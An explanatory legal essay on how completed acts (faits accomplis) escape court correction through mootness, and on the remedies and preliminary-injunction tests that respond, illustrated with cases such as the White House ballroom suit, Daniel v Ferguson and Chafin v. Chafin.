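# Mootness, faits accomplis and the limits of after-the-fact legal remedies

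## What can a court do about an act that is already finished?

A *fait accompli*, French for "accomplished fact", is an act completed before anyone with the authority to stop it can do so. Its completion then limits what a court or legislature can decide about it. For example, a company might buy a rival and combine the two workforces while competition officials are still asking questions, or an agency might dismiss its staff before a judge has read their complaint. A judge may later find such an act unlawful, but that finding does not by itself reverse it.

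Most of the difficulty comes from timing. Lawsuits are slow because both sides need to gather evidence and answer each other, while the acts people sue over are often quick. The Congressional Research Service's *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government* (2026) puts the median time from filing to trial in US federal civil cases at 33.7 months for the year ending in June 2026. More than a quarter of civil cases had been pending for over three years, and the median appeal took just over ten months. Most suits end earlier, by settlement or by a ruling without trial. Still, someone who acts quickly has an advantage because they may finish years before a court can judge the act.

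### One lawsuit, from complaint to stay

In October 2025 the US government demolished the East Wing of the White House, at President Trump's direction, to make room for a ballroom. The National Trust for Historic Preservation, a charity, sued on 12 December. By then no order could save the East Wing, so the Trust asked for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) against further work until the project had been reviewed and authorised. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service* records the early stages of the case.

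A suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff, the party suing, sets out why the court has power over the case, what the defendant did wrong and what order would help. The Trust asked for two kinds of interim order along with its complaint. A temporary restraining order is for emergencies. A judge can make it before hearing the other side, and it lasts no more than 14 days, according to the U.S. Courts website. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the other side and can last until the judge decides the case.

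Judge Richard Leon held a hearing four days after the filing and refused the restraining order the next day. The government had assured him that its plans were not final and that it would build nothing above ground before April 2026. He did not yet see irreparable harm that was certain and imminent. Harm is irreparable if a later judgment, including one for money, could not adequately repair it. He warned that if underground work fixed the ballroom's size in the meantime, the government "should be prepared to take it down".

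In February Leon also refused a preliminary injunction, because the Trust had brought its claims under the wrong law. The Trust rewrote its complaint within days and asked again. Kunzelman and Weissert (2026), in *Judge orders White House ballroom construction to halt*, reported on 31 March that Leon now thought the Trust was likely to win and had barred further work without approval from Congress.

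A losing party normally has to wait for the final judgment before it can appeal, but it can immediately appeal an order that grants or refuses an injunction. It can also ask for a stay, which suspends a judgment, an injunction or an official act while a court considers it. Leon initially stayed his own injunction. In *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service* (2026), the D.C. Circuit extended that stay to 17 April and sent the case back to him, and on 16 April he entered a preliminary injunction again. The D.C. Circuit upheld it in August. In *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts then suspended the injunction in a one-sentence order. Ten days later, the full Supreme Court voted five to four to keep it suspended, with Roberts in the minority.

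According to OPB's *Supreme Court lets White House continue construction on Trump’s $400 million ballroom* (2026), the majority found that the Trust probably lacked standing, which requires that the person suing has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury of their own. Roberts thought the construction "likely unlawful". According to the docket entry, the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 26A203*, the stay lasts until the Court either declines to take the case or decides it.

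All of these orders were provisional. A court decides whether the ballroom is lawful only after a trial, or by summary judgment, which is a ruling without trial on undisputed facts. Construction continued in the meantime. In December the work had not gone far enough to justify an order. JURIST's *US Supreme Court clears way for Trump White House ballroom* (2026) reported that by the end of August the Justice Department was describing the ballroom as 65 per cent complete, five storeys deep and 70 feet tall, and arguing that too much of it had been built for a court to stop the work.

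In *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (2026), the law professor Samuel Bray thinks the main purpose of a preliminary injunction is to protect the court's eventual choice of remedies, so that neither party can use the delay of litigation to take that choice away. One of his examples is a defendant who tears down a disputed house.

### What each remedy can still reach

Suppose a covenant (a promise attached to the land) entitles Mrs Hale to forbid the demolition of the old house next door. A developer buys the house, hears that Hale is about to go to court, and demolishes it on a Saturday night. On Monday the developer sells the empty plot to a couple who have never heard of the covenant.

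| Remedy | What the judge does | What it can do once the house is down |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction forbidding an act | Orders the developer not to demolish | Nothing for this house; it may save the next one |
| Injunction ordering an act | Orders the developer to rebuild | Produces a copy, if someone can still build on the plot |
| Declaration | States who was in the right, and orders nothing | Settles that the developer broke the covenant |
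| Vacatur | Wipes out a rule, decision or judgment | Cancels a demolition permit, if the town gave one; the house stays down |
| Rescission | Unwinds a contract, each side handing back what it received | Lets the couple out of their purchase if the developer deceived them; Hale is not a party to that contract |
| Restitution | Makes the defendant give up a gain made at someone else's expense | Strips the developer of its profit, if the judge accepts that it came at Hale's expense |
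| Damages | Orders payment for a loss | Gives Hale what the court thinks she lost |

The most important remedy for a fait accompli is an order to restore the earlier position, which American judges have long had the power to make. In *Porter v. Lee* (1946), a Kentucky landlord wanted a family out of an apartment, and the official who enforced wartime rent control sued to prevent the eviction. He lost in the trial court, and the family had to leave while his appeal was pending. The appeal court dismissed the case, reasoning that there was no longer an eviction to prevent. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that when a defendant who knows of an injunction suit completes the act anyway, the court can order the earlier position restored.

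Lawyers call that earlier position the status quo. A passage quoted in *Vicksburg, S. and P. Ry. Co. v. Webster Sand* defines it as the last peaceable and uncontested condition before the dispute, and adds that a wrongdoer may not "shelter himself behind a suddenly and secretly changed status". On that definition, the status quo in Hale's case is a standing house, even if the plot is empty by the day of the hearing.

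### How acting first changes the right

Hale had something on Saturday afternoon that she did not have on Sunday morning, and the usual vocabulary for it comes from Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. They asked how the law protects a right once it has decided who holds it. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the right must buy it from the holder, at a price the holder accepts. The holder can simply refuse. Under a *liability rule*, anyone may take or destroy the right so long as they pay a price that a court or other public body sets, and the holder's complaint that she would have asked for more gets her nowhere. (Some rights, in their scheme, the holder may not sell at all.)

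An injunction against demolition gives Hale a property rule, while damages after a demolition give her a liability rule. In an invented example, Hale would not release the covenant for less than $200,000, and the developer expects to gain $120,000 from a cleared plot. No bargain is possible, so the house stands as long as an injunction protects it. If the developer demolishes the house first, and a court awards Hale the $50,000 it finds her own home has lost in value, the developer still gains $70,000, and Hale loses $150,000 by her own valuation.

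More generally, call the developer's gain *G*, the holder's true valuation *V*, the court's figure *D*, and the chance that the holder sues and wins *p*. While the property rule holds, the demolition goes ahead only if *G* is at least *V*. A developer who acts first and cares only about money has reason to demolish whenever *G* exceeds *p* × *D*. When *G* falls between *p* × *D* and *V*, the holder could have refused the project, but it now happens anyway. If Hale has only an even chance of suing and winning, *p* × *D* in her case is $25,000.

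Calabresi and Melamed ask why thieves should not just be made to pay for what they take. Part of their answer is that thieves do not always get caught, which is the *p* above. But they would want to punish thieves even if the police caught every one, because a court can only approximate what a thing is worth to its owner. If a landowner says his plot is worth $12,000 to him and his neighbours have sold identical plots for $10,000, nobody can tell whether he is bluffing or fond of the place. A taker's willingness to pay the court's price therefore does not prove that the thing is worth more to the taker than to the owner. Calabresi and Melamed favour adding an "undefinable kicker" to the penalty to deter people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever it suits them.

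Even a developer who honestly believes the covenant is void will demolish too readily. Brooks and Schwartz, in *Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine*, point out that when it is unclear who holds a right, people count the full benefits of their own conduct but discount the harm to others by the chance that the right is theirs.

Liability rules still make sense where bargaining is likely to fail. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract that 1,000 people own in equal parcels, each worth $8,000 to its owner, which a town would pay $10 million to turn into a park. The park is worth $2 million more than the land, but a few owners who hold out for a share of the surplus can block it. A compulsory purchase at a fixed price solves the problem. Accidents are similar, since drivers cannot bargain in advance with everyone they might hit. Neither reason excuses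 the developer, which knew it needed Hale's consent and could have asked for it. The switch to a liability rule is also not always profitable, because a judge who orders restitution takes away the $120,000, and some statutes allow punitive damages on top of the loss. But it is uncertain whether Hale will get either remedy, and she did not need them before Saturday night.

### Four routes past correction

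Finished acts escape correction in four ways, and Hale could run into all of them.

A plaintiff may ask only for an order forbidding a developer from demolishing a house in breach of a covenant. If the developer demolishes the house before the court rules, the case is moot, and the court must dismiss it because no order it could make would still help the plaintiff. The judge cannot even rule on whether the developer broke the covenant. A complaint that also asks for rebuilding and damages will usually avoid this.

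A builder can copy a demolished house but cannot bring back the original, and how much that matters depends on what was valuable about it. Developers demolished the Carlton Tavern, a London pub from the early 1920s, on 8 April 2015, just before it was due to receive protected status. Historic England's *Demolished Pub To Be Rebuilt* (2015) reports that within a month a council committee had agreed to order a facsimile. The developers appealed and lost, and BBC News' *Maida Vale pub rebuilt after demolition serves first indoor drinks* describes regulars back inside in 2021 among some fittings salvaged from the rubble. The remedy worked for a building, after six years, but a similar order would do nothing for a trade secret that a defendant had already published.

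The young couple are a different sort of obstacle because they did nothing wrong. They have taken out a mortgage and perhaps poured foundations. Their reliance interest is what they stand to lose because they arranged their affairs on the assumption that the act was valid. A judge who orders the old house rebuilt on their land makes them bear the loss from the developer's wrong. The council in London anticipated this problem. Its notice barred the developers from selling the site until they had rebuilt the pub, according to the Brewery History Society's *Carlton Tavern, Kilburn*.

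The remaining remedy is money, which can fail because it cannot replace what was lost or because the defendant has none. If Hale loved the house, no market price captures her loss. If the developer was a shell company that paid out its profits on Tuesday, a judgment against it is worth very little. Sidak, in *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?*, is sceptical of both objections in business disputes, since economists can usually estimate the injury with reasonable confidence and bankruptcy law already deals with defendants who cannot pay. These points help Hale less, because her loss is not a business loss and in a bankruptcy she would share what remained with the other creditors.

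When one remedy is unavailable, Hale often still has another. If nobody can restore the house but the developer is solvent, she gets a payment. If the developer is nearly broke but still owns the plot, she may get the plot put to a use she can accept. But if the developer demolishes the house, sells the plot and empties its accounts within three days, she has very little left to ask for.

### Why judges leave some finished acts alone

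Courts sometimes have good reason to leave a finished act in place. People could not plan if every sale, appointment or permit stayed open to challenge forever, so legislatures set deadlines for suing and courts decline to hear a decided case again. Undoing an act can also cause new harm, including to people who had no part in it.

Undoing a finished act can also be wasteful. In *Lawrence v. St. Louis–San Francisco Railway* (1929), a railway in Oklahoma wanted to move its repair shops from Sapulpa to West Tulsa, and a federal court issued an interim injunction that let it do so despite a state commission's order. The opponents could have suspended the injunction by posting a bond but declined, and the railway moved the shops. The Supreme Court then reversed the injunction, and the opponents demanded the shops back. Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for the Court, accepted that the railway had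 taken the risk of having to return them, but upheld the lower court's refusal to order it. The move had cost $150,000 and was saving at least $33,500 a month. Moving back, with the improvements needed for good service at Sapulpa, would have cost about $3.3 million and made train service worse.

Unlike the railway, which had moved with a court's permission, the English builder in *Daniel v Ferguson* (1891) had none. He learned on a Saturday that his neighbour would ask a court the following Friday to stop a wall that threatened the neighbour's light. He set a large number of men to work through the night and most of Sunday, and by Monday evening the wall was 39 feet high. According to isurv's *Daniel v Ferguson*, the Court of Appeal upheld an order to pull the wall down even before the trial, although it was sound, because letting it stand would have encouraged other builders to hurry.

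## When does a finished act end the lawsuit?

A court can order a wall pulled down only while it still has a case to decide. The mootness rule comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which gives federal courts power over "Cases" and "Controversies". The Supreme Court reads those words as requiring a dispute that stays live from the complaint to the last appeal.

A completed act does not always end the lawsuit. Under a test that dates to the Supreme Court's 1895 decision in *Mills v. Green*, a case is moot if an event makes it impossible for the court to grant the plaintiff "any effectual relief whatever".

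Lawrence Mills wanted to vote for the delegates who would rewrite South Carolina's constitution. He claimed that the state's registration laws had unlawfully kept him off the rolls, and in April 1895 he sued the county registration official. A judge issued an injunction, but an appeals court reversed it in June. The election took place in August. Mills did not appeal to the Supreme Court until 4 September, and the convention had assembled by the time the Court docketed his appeal on the 19th. He had asked only to vote in that election, and no order could now make that possible, so the Court dismissed the appeal without deciding whether the registration laws were valid. The convention went on to adopt a constitution that took the vote from most of the state's Black citizens. In *Jones v. Montague* (1904), the Supreme Court dismissed a case brought by Virginia voters for the same reason.

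### How little relief is enough

Mills had nothing left to ask for. Most plaintiffs do, and it can be very little.

In the 1980s the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, wanted two tapes of conversations between Church of Scientology officials and their lawyers. The Church lost in the trial court and could not get a stay, so the IRS received copies while the Church was appealing. The appeal court dismissed the appeal as moot. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), a unanimous Supreme Court disagreed. No order could make the agents forget what they had heard, but a judge could make the government return or destroy its copies, and this partial remedy was enough to keep the appeal from being moot.

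A case can survive a finished act even if the remedy might not work, as the Supreme Court held in *Chafin v. Chafin* (2013). Jeffrey Chafin, an American soldier, and his British wife Lynne disagreed about whether their daughter's home was in Alabama or Scotland. A federal judge in Alabama decided it was Scotland and refused a stay, and within hours Lynne Chafin had left the country with the girl. The appeal court dismissed the father's appeal as moot. Before the Supreme Court, the mother argued that American courts had no authority to order the child back and that Scotland would ignore such an order anyway. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Court, answered that the courts' authority to order the return affected whether the father should win, not whether the case was moot. Even if Scotland ignored the order, American courts still had power over the mother personally and could penalise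 her for disobedience, and she might simply comply. The father also wanted to cancel an order that he pay her more than $94,000 in costs, and a concrete interest in the outcome, "however small", is enough to keep a case from being moot.

Roberts also reasoned that the opposite rule would give parents who won in the trial court a reason to leave at once. Judges would respond by routinely granting stays to protect the right to appeal, and children would wait months to go home even when the appeal was hopeless.

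Plaintiffs must still allege facts showing that a remedy is possible. In the Third Circuit's *Smith v. President United States of America* (2025), federal workers had challenged President Biden's COVID-19 vaccine mandates, which he revoked in 2023. Citing the Scientology case, they asked the court to make the government account for their medical information and prove that it had destroyed the information. But their complaint contained no facts showing that they had ever provided any, and the court found the case moot. Bankruptcy is a different kind of exception because courts there sometimes dismiss an appeal even though relief is still possible, a practice called equitable mootness.

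### When the defendant finishes during the suit

The rule in *Porter v. Lee*, the case of the evicted Kentucky family, was already old. The Court had stated it for buildings and railways in *Mills v. Green*, where it said a court could order the work undone or award damages instead. In *Jones v. SEC* (1936) the Court put it more strongly, saying that a defendant who has notice of an injunction suit acts at his own peril even if no judge has issued an interim order.

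A completed building therefore does not automatically end a case. In *Columbia Basin Land Protection Association v. Schlesinger* (1981), a federal appeal court refused to treat a dispute over power-line towers as moot just because the towers were up. Workers could still take them down or move them. If finished construction were enough to end a case, any agency could skip its environmental review, build quickly and then plead mootness. In *Codlin v. Kohlhausen* (1901), by contrast, the Supreme Court dismissed an appeal about county bonds in New Mexico after officials had sold the bonds and spent the proceeds on a courthouse and jail. The two decisions are more consistent than they look, because removing the courthouse would not have taken the bonds back from their buyers.

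Even so, the rule seldom gives plaintiffs what they want. It covers only defendants who have notice of a suit, so it does not help against someone who finishes before receiving notice, as the government did with the East Wing. Judges also have discretion and may decide that putting things back would be too wasteful, as in the case of the Oklahoma railway shops.

Congress can also make the act lawful. The Court in *Mills* gave the example of a bridge over the Ohio River at Wheeling. In May 1852 the Supreme Court held that the bridge unlawfully obstructed boats and ordered the company to raise or remove it. In August Congress authorised the bridge as it stood. A storm blew it down two years later, and the company rebuilt it in defiance of a new injunction. The Court still held that the 1852 statute had made its order to raise or remove the bridge unenforceable.

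A defendant can also transfer the disputed property to someone outside the lawsuit. In the D.C. Circuit's *Defend Arlington v. United States Department of Defense* (2025), the plaintiffs had sued to keep a Confederate memorial in Arlington National Cemetery. The trial judge dismissed their complaint on 12 December 2023, and the Defense Department removed the memorial before they appealed. In August 2024, with the appeal pending, the Army gave the memorial to the state of Virginia. The memorial was still in a Defense Department facility when the court ruled, and it could physically have been returned. But Virginia now owned it and was not a party to the suit, so the court held that it could not provide a remedy.

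The D.C. Circuit distinguished its own decision in *Lemon v. Geren* (2008). In that case, the Army had transferred a base to a state development corporation, which then sold it to a private investment trust. Everyone involved in the transfer was before the court, so a judge could undo it. A careful plaintiff will therefore try to add the new owner to the suit. That would have been hard in the Arlington case, because the gift came so late and states are generally immune from private suits in federal court.

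### When the defendant might do it again

A plaintiff can sometimes continue a lawsuit when a court has nothing left to undo, if the dispute is "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The phrase comes from *Southern Pacific Terminal Co. v. ICC* (1911), which concerned a regulator's order that had expired after two years. The act must be too brief to litigate fully, such as a ban on a particular weekend's march, and the same plaintiff must have a reasonable expectation of facing it again.

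The Arlington plaintiffs met neither requirement of the exception. Nearly two years had passed between the decision to remove the memorial and the gift to Virginia, and the D.C. Circuit thought it plain that the memorial could "never be removed from Arlington again". That August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was bringing it back. The exception is useful for disputes over elections and protests, which recur, but it offers very little to someone trying to save a unique object.

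Courts are also wary of defendants who stop what they are doing once someone sues, because they could win a dismissal and start again. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a company had discharged more mercury into a South Carolina river than its permit allowed, but had since complied with the permit and closed the plant. The Supreme Court held that the case was moot only if the company proved it was "absolutely clear" that the violations could not reasonably be expected to recur.

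The Supreme Court confirmed in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) that governments have to meet the same standard. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, sued, alleging that the government had put him on the No Fly List and that FBI agents had offered to help him get off it if he informed on members of his religious community. In 2016 the government took him off the list and asked the judge to dismiss the case, and it later declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Court held unanimously that this did not make the case moot, because the government might still relist him if he did the same things again. Law360's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre* records that in August 2025 an appeals court relied on the decision to revive a former airman's claim.

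The defendant's reason for stopping matters a great deal. In the vaccine case, the Third Circuit accepted that Biden had revoked the mandates because circumstances had changed, and it saw no sign that the mandates would return. The plaintiffs objected that any president could reissue them with a signature. The court replied that if this possibility were enough to prevent mootness, no suit against the government would ever be moot.

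Timing was decisive in the D.C. Circuit's *National Council of Nonprofits v. Office of Management and Budget* (2026). On 27 January 2025 the White House budget office sent federal agencies a memorandum telling them to pause grants, loans and other assistance from 5 p.m. the next day. Organisations that depended on the money sued shortly after noon on the 28th. By about 1.30 p.m. they had a copy of new guidance, in which the budget office said the pause covered only programmes affected by the president's recent executive orders. On the 29th the office rescinded the memorandum, but the press secretary wrote that this was "NOT a rescission of the federal funding freeze". The trial judge was not convinced that the freeze was over, and issued a restraining order and then a preliminary injunction.

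In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit vacated the injunction because the case was probably moot. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan reasoned that the government had disowned a blanket freeze before it knew of any lawsuit, so it could hardly have been trying to avoid a court ruling. Some payments stayed frozen after the government rescinded the memorandum, but the plaintiffs had challenged only the memorandum, not what agencies did to carry it out.

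Plaintiffs in Rhode Island had challenged the agencies' acts too. The First Circuit upheld their injunction against the same memorandum, relying partly on a finding that its effects had continued. Anyone who sues over a policy should therefore also challenge the acts that carry it out, because an official can withdraw the document and leave the money frozen.

### Claims for money

A claim for damages is the most reliable way to keep a case from becoming moot, because a court can order payment for an act that nobody can reverse. In *Wiley v. Sinkler*, decided soon after Mills lost, the Supreme Court (1900) held that a federal court had jurisdiction over a South Carolina man's claim for more than $2,000 against officials who had refused his vote, although the election was long over. He still had to allege that he was a registered voter.

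The damages sought can be tiny. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), a public college in Georgia had stopped a student, Chike Uzuegbunam, from speaking about his religion on campus, and changed its policy after he sued. He asked for nominal damages, a token amount such as a dollar that a court awards for the violation of a right. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that this claim kept the case alive because the violation was complete and the dollar would provide some redress. Roberts, dissenting, objected that a judge who awards a dollar is just giving an opinion on the law. He and Justice Brett Kavanaugh also thought that a defendant should be able to end such a case by accepting a judgment for the dollar.

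Damages are often unavailable against the defendants best placed to act quickly. The federal government is immune from damages claims unless Congress has consented to them, and states have a similar immunity. Individual officials usually escape liability unless they violated clearly established law. The organisations in the funding case asked only for a declaration and an injunction.

### What happens to the earlier ruling

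When a case becomes moot during an appeal, the losing party is left with a ruling that no higher court can review. Under *United States v. Munsingwear* (1950), the appeals court normally vacates that ruling and orders the lower court to dismiss the case. The parties can then litigate the same question if it comes up again. In *Munsingwear*, the government had never asked the appeals court to vacate the ruling, so the ruling stood and defeated the government's next claim.

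When a case becomes moot on appeal, whether the court vacates the judgment below depends largely on who caused the mootness. The losing party can usually get the judgment vacated if outside events or the winner's actions made the case moot, but it usually forfeits that remedy if it settles or drops its appeal.

In the Second Circuit's *American Association of University Professors v. United States Department of Justice* (2026), judges disagreed about who was responsible. The government had cut about $400 million in funding to Columbia University and demanded changes to its programmes and structure. Columbia did not sue, but two unions representing its professors did. In June 2025 the trial judge dismissed their case for lack of standing, because the grants belonged to Columbia. The unions appealed. In July, Columbia agreed to certain reforms and got most of the money back.

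At first the unions insisted that the case was not moot, because the deal left some grants cancelled and entrenched the restrictions on academic freedom that they were suing over. In March 2026 they withdrew their claims and joined the government in asking the court to dismiss the case and vacate the ruling against the unions. Two of the three judges agreed, reasoning that the government and Columbia had made the lawsuit largely superfluous. Without vacatur, they added, the winner in a trial court could moot nearly all of a case and leave the loser either to accept the ruling or to keep litigating for very little.

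Judge Steven Menashi dissented. The unions had told the court that the deal made their injuries worse, so he thought they had ended the case themselves by giving up. Menashi is right about what the unions had argued, but the majority's worry about incentives is serious. The government ended most of this dispute by dealing with someone outside the lawsuit, and no court ruled on whether it could lawfully use the grants as leverage.

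Vacatur can also take away a plaintiff's victory. Hampton Dellinger, who headed the federal office that protects whistleblowers, won a judgment that President Trump had dismissed him unlawfully. Mealey's *D.C. Circuit* (2025) reports that the appeal court granted Dellinger's request to dismiss the government's appeal as moot and vacated the judgment in his favour. A defendant may obtain vacatur even when its own action made the case moot. In *Hassoun v. Searls* (2020), which both the majority and Menashi discussed, the government deported a man while his case was on appeal. The Second Circuit vacated the ruling in his favour because immigration law had required the deportation anyway.

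### Who pays when a case ends early

American litigants normally pay their own lawyers, but a civil rights statute lets courts award fees to a "prevailing party". The drivers in *Lackey v. Stinnie*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2025, had challenged a Virginia law that suspended their licences for unpaid court fines. They won a preliminary injunction in December 2018 and could drive again. Before the trial, the state's motor vehicle commissioner persuaded the judge to pause the case because the legislature was likely to repeal the law. The legislature repealed it in 2020, and both sides agreed that the case was moot.

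The Court held, seven to two, that the drivers had not prevailed and could not recover fees, because a party prevails only when a court conclusively resolves a claim and grants lasting relief. A preliminary injunction rests on a prediction about who will win. Eleven federal appeal courts had accepted that at least some preliminary injunctions could justify fees.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, pointed out that the commissioner had lobbied for the repeal, telling legislators that it would get the lawsuit dismissed and save his department legal costs. She also gave the example of protesters who win an order letting them demonstrate at a Saturday parade. The order gives them everything they need, and their case ends when the parade does. Under the majority's rule, their lawyers cannot recover fees for it. The rule therefore discourages suits that prevent a *fait accompli*, in which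 only an interim order can come in time.

### Can defendants moot cases at will?

Critics of mootness argue that defendants, and governments in particular, can end a case whenever they expect to lose it. In *Federal Bureau of Investigation et al v Yonas Fikre* (2023), a brief in Fikre's case, the American Civil Liberties Union accused the government of having "systematically used terse assertions" about people's No Fly List status to moot their lawsuits. Jackson noted that agencies could also refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, then release the documents just before judgment and avoid paying the other side's fees. Congress changed the rule on fees in those cases to address the problem.

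The majority in *Lackey* considered the fear of strategic mooting speculative, because damages claims survive and a defendant who stops the challenged conduct must still satisfy the *Laidlaw* test. There is also good reason to have a mootness rule, since a ruling on a repealed law changes nothing for the parties. The Virginia drivers, for example, already had their licences back.

Defendants can also lose arguments about mootness. The Defense Department withdrew a rule on how long noncitizen soldiers had to serve before seeking citizenship by a faster route, but still wanted to appeal a ruling on it. In its *Supplemental Brief for Appellants* (2025), the department argued that the case was not moot because it might adopt a new rule. The court dismissed the appeal, according to Sullivan's *DC Circ. Tosses DOD's Time-In-Service Appeal As Moot* (2025).

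The critics are close to the truth about defendants who complete an act, though they overstate their case against defendants who stop one. A government that withdraws a policy has to show that it will not bring the policy back, but a government that removes a monument and gives it away has no such burden in practice, because it cannot repeat the act. Its opponents must rely on an order to restore the monument, which fails if the new owner is not a party to the suit, or on damages, which they may have no right to claim. In the Arlington case, less than eight months passed between the trial judge's ruling and the gift to Virginia.

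## What must be shown to stop an act before it is done?

The Arlington plaintiffs halted the Army's removal of the memorial for one day. On 18 December 2023, after they had lost in Washington, a judge in Virginia ordered the work to pause because they had told him it was disturbing graves. He visited the cemetery, saw no disturbed graves and lifted the order the next day. Workers took the memorial down that week.

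An interim order is the best protection against a *fait accompli* because it stops the act before there is anything to undo. But the judge has to predict who will win, based on limited evidence and sometimes after hearing only one side. Most of the conditions for these orders exist to limit the damage when the prediction is wrong.

### Emergency orders

Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may issue a temporary restraining order without notice to the defendant only if the plaintiff swears to specific facts showing that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the defendant can respond. The plaintiff's lawyer must also certify any efforts to notify the defendant, or explain why notice should not be required. One good reason is that the defendant would use the warning to finish the act before the court could stop it, as the builder in *Daniel v Ferguson*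 tried to do.

An order to stop an act may be invalid if the people seeking it had no good reason for not trying to notify the other side. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), officials in Maryland obtained an order against a white supremacist rally without trying to tell the organisers, and the Supreme Court held it invalid for that reason.

A judge can extend the 14-day limit for good cause by up to another 14 days, or longer if the defendant agrees. After giving the plaintiff two days' notice, a defendant who had no notice can ask the judge to lift the order.

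The plaintiff must also give security, usually a bond, to cover the defendant's costs and losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The same requirement applies to preliminary injunctions, though the federal government is exempt as a plaintiff. The judge sets the amount, and a wrongly restrained defendant can usually recover no more than that. In suits against the government, judges have often asked for a token sum or nothing. In March 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to start demanding security. Most charities could not afford a bond that covered the full cost of delaying a $400 million building.

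### Injunctions and stays

The modern test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The US Navy was training crews off southern California to find submarines with sonar, which environmental groups said injured whales and dolphins. A trial judge allowed the exercises but restricted the use of sonar. The appeal court upheld the restrictions, reasoning that plaintiffs with a strong case needed to show only a possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court held that this was too lenient. A plaintiff must show that:

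- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of equities, meaning the hardship to each side, tips in its favour; and
- the order is in the public interest.

The Court held that even if the groups had shown irreparable harm, the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed it, and it did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed to the Navy's own prediction of about 170,000 disturbances of marine mammals, more than 8,000 of them involving temporary hearing loss. The Navy also planned to publish its full environmental study only after the exercises were over, which she thought defeated the study's purpose.

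Ginsburg did not think *Winter* had abolished the "sliding scale", under which a plaintiff facing very serious harm can get an injunction with a somewhat weaker case. Appeals courts still disagree about this. The Second and Ninth Circuits, which include New York and California, kept a version of the scale, while the Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia, rejected it.

The test for a stay is nearly the same. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a man from Cameroon asked a court to suspend his deportation while it reviewed his case. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the applicant has made a strong showing that he is likely to succeed, whether he will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most. Courts apply much the same test to stays of execution.

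A request for a stay can also shift the burden of proving irreparable harm from the plaintiff to the defendant. Neighbours who want an injunction against a building project, for example, have to prove that the project would cause them irreparable harm. If they win and the builder asks for a stay, the builder has to prove that obeying the injunction would cause it irreparable harm.

### What counts as irreparable

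Judges readily accept that the loss of a particular house, forest or historic site is irreparable, because money cannot buy another. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the Supreme Court treated even a brief loss of the freedom of speech as irreparable. Lost income usually does not qualify, since a court can order the defendant to pay it later. It may qualify if the defendant is insolvent or immune from damages, or if the loss would put the plaintiff out of business before the case is decided. The harm must also be imminent, which is hard to believe when the plaintiff has waited months to ask for help.

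After reading more than 1,400 cases, the law professor Douglas Laycock argued in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* (1990) that this requirement hardly affects final orders. When plaintiffs had proved a violation and wanted a permanent injunction, judges almost never refused because damages would be enough. They treated damages as adequate only if the plaintiff could use the money to replace the specific thing at stake. When they did refuse an injunction, they had another reason, such as a burden on the defendant out of all proportion to the benefit, as with the Oklahoma railway shops.

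Laycock thought the irreparable injury requirement did matter before trial. The plaintiff has not yet proved anything, and an injunction restrains a defendant who may turn out to be in the right. Judges therefore require the plaintiff to show harm that will occur before the final judgment and that the judgment could not repair.

The Supreme Court later complicated the first half of his argument, though his account of the emergency stage has held up better. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Court required a patent owner to prove irreparable injury even for a permanent injunction. Gergen, Golden and Smith found in *The Supreme Court's Accidental Revolution?* (2012) that lower courts had extended this requirement well beyond patents.

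### Posner's formula

In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a company that made surgical staplers had tried to end its contract with its distributor, and the distributor had won a preliminary injunction to keep the contract alive. Judge Richard Posner, upholding the injunction for the Seventh Circuit, expressed the judge's choice as a formula. The judge should grant an injunction only if

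**P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd**

*P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, so 1 − *P* is the probability that the defendant will. *Hp* is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and *Hd* is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the injunction, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it.

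Suppose a distributor has a 60 per cent chance of winning and would lose $500,000 without an injunction, while the manufacturer would lose $400,000 with one. Refusing the injunction has an expected cost of 0.6 × $500,000, or $300,000. Granting it has an expected cost of 0.4 × $400,000, or $160,000, so the judge should grant it. If the distributor's chance were 30 per cent, the expected cost would be $150,000 for refusing and $280,000 for granting, and the judge should refuse.

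Rearranging the formula gives the lowest chance of success that justifies an injunction:

**P > Hd ÷ (Hp + Hd)**

Here the threshold is 400,000 ÷ 900,000, or about 44 per cent.

The threshold can be much lower when only the plaintiff's harm is permanent. In the invented case of Mrs Hale, the demolition of the house next door cost her $150,000 more than a court would award. An injunction would only have delayed the developer. If each month of delay costs $5,000 and the trial is six months away, *Hd* is $30,000 and the threshold is one in six. If Hale's uncompensated loss were $3 million, the threshold would fall to about 1 per cent, so nearly any claim would justify an injunction.

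A strict reading of *Winter* prevents that. If "likely" to win means a better than even chance, Hale loses her motion when her chance of winning the case is 40 per cent, however much she cares about the house. Yet on the first set of figures, refusing the motion has an expected cost of $60,000 and granting it $18,000. Judges who use a sliding scale can grant the motion in that case and save the house.

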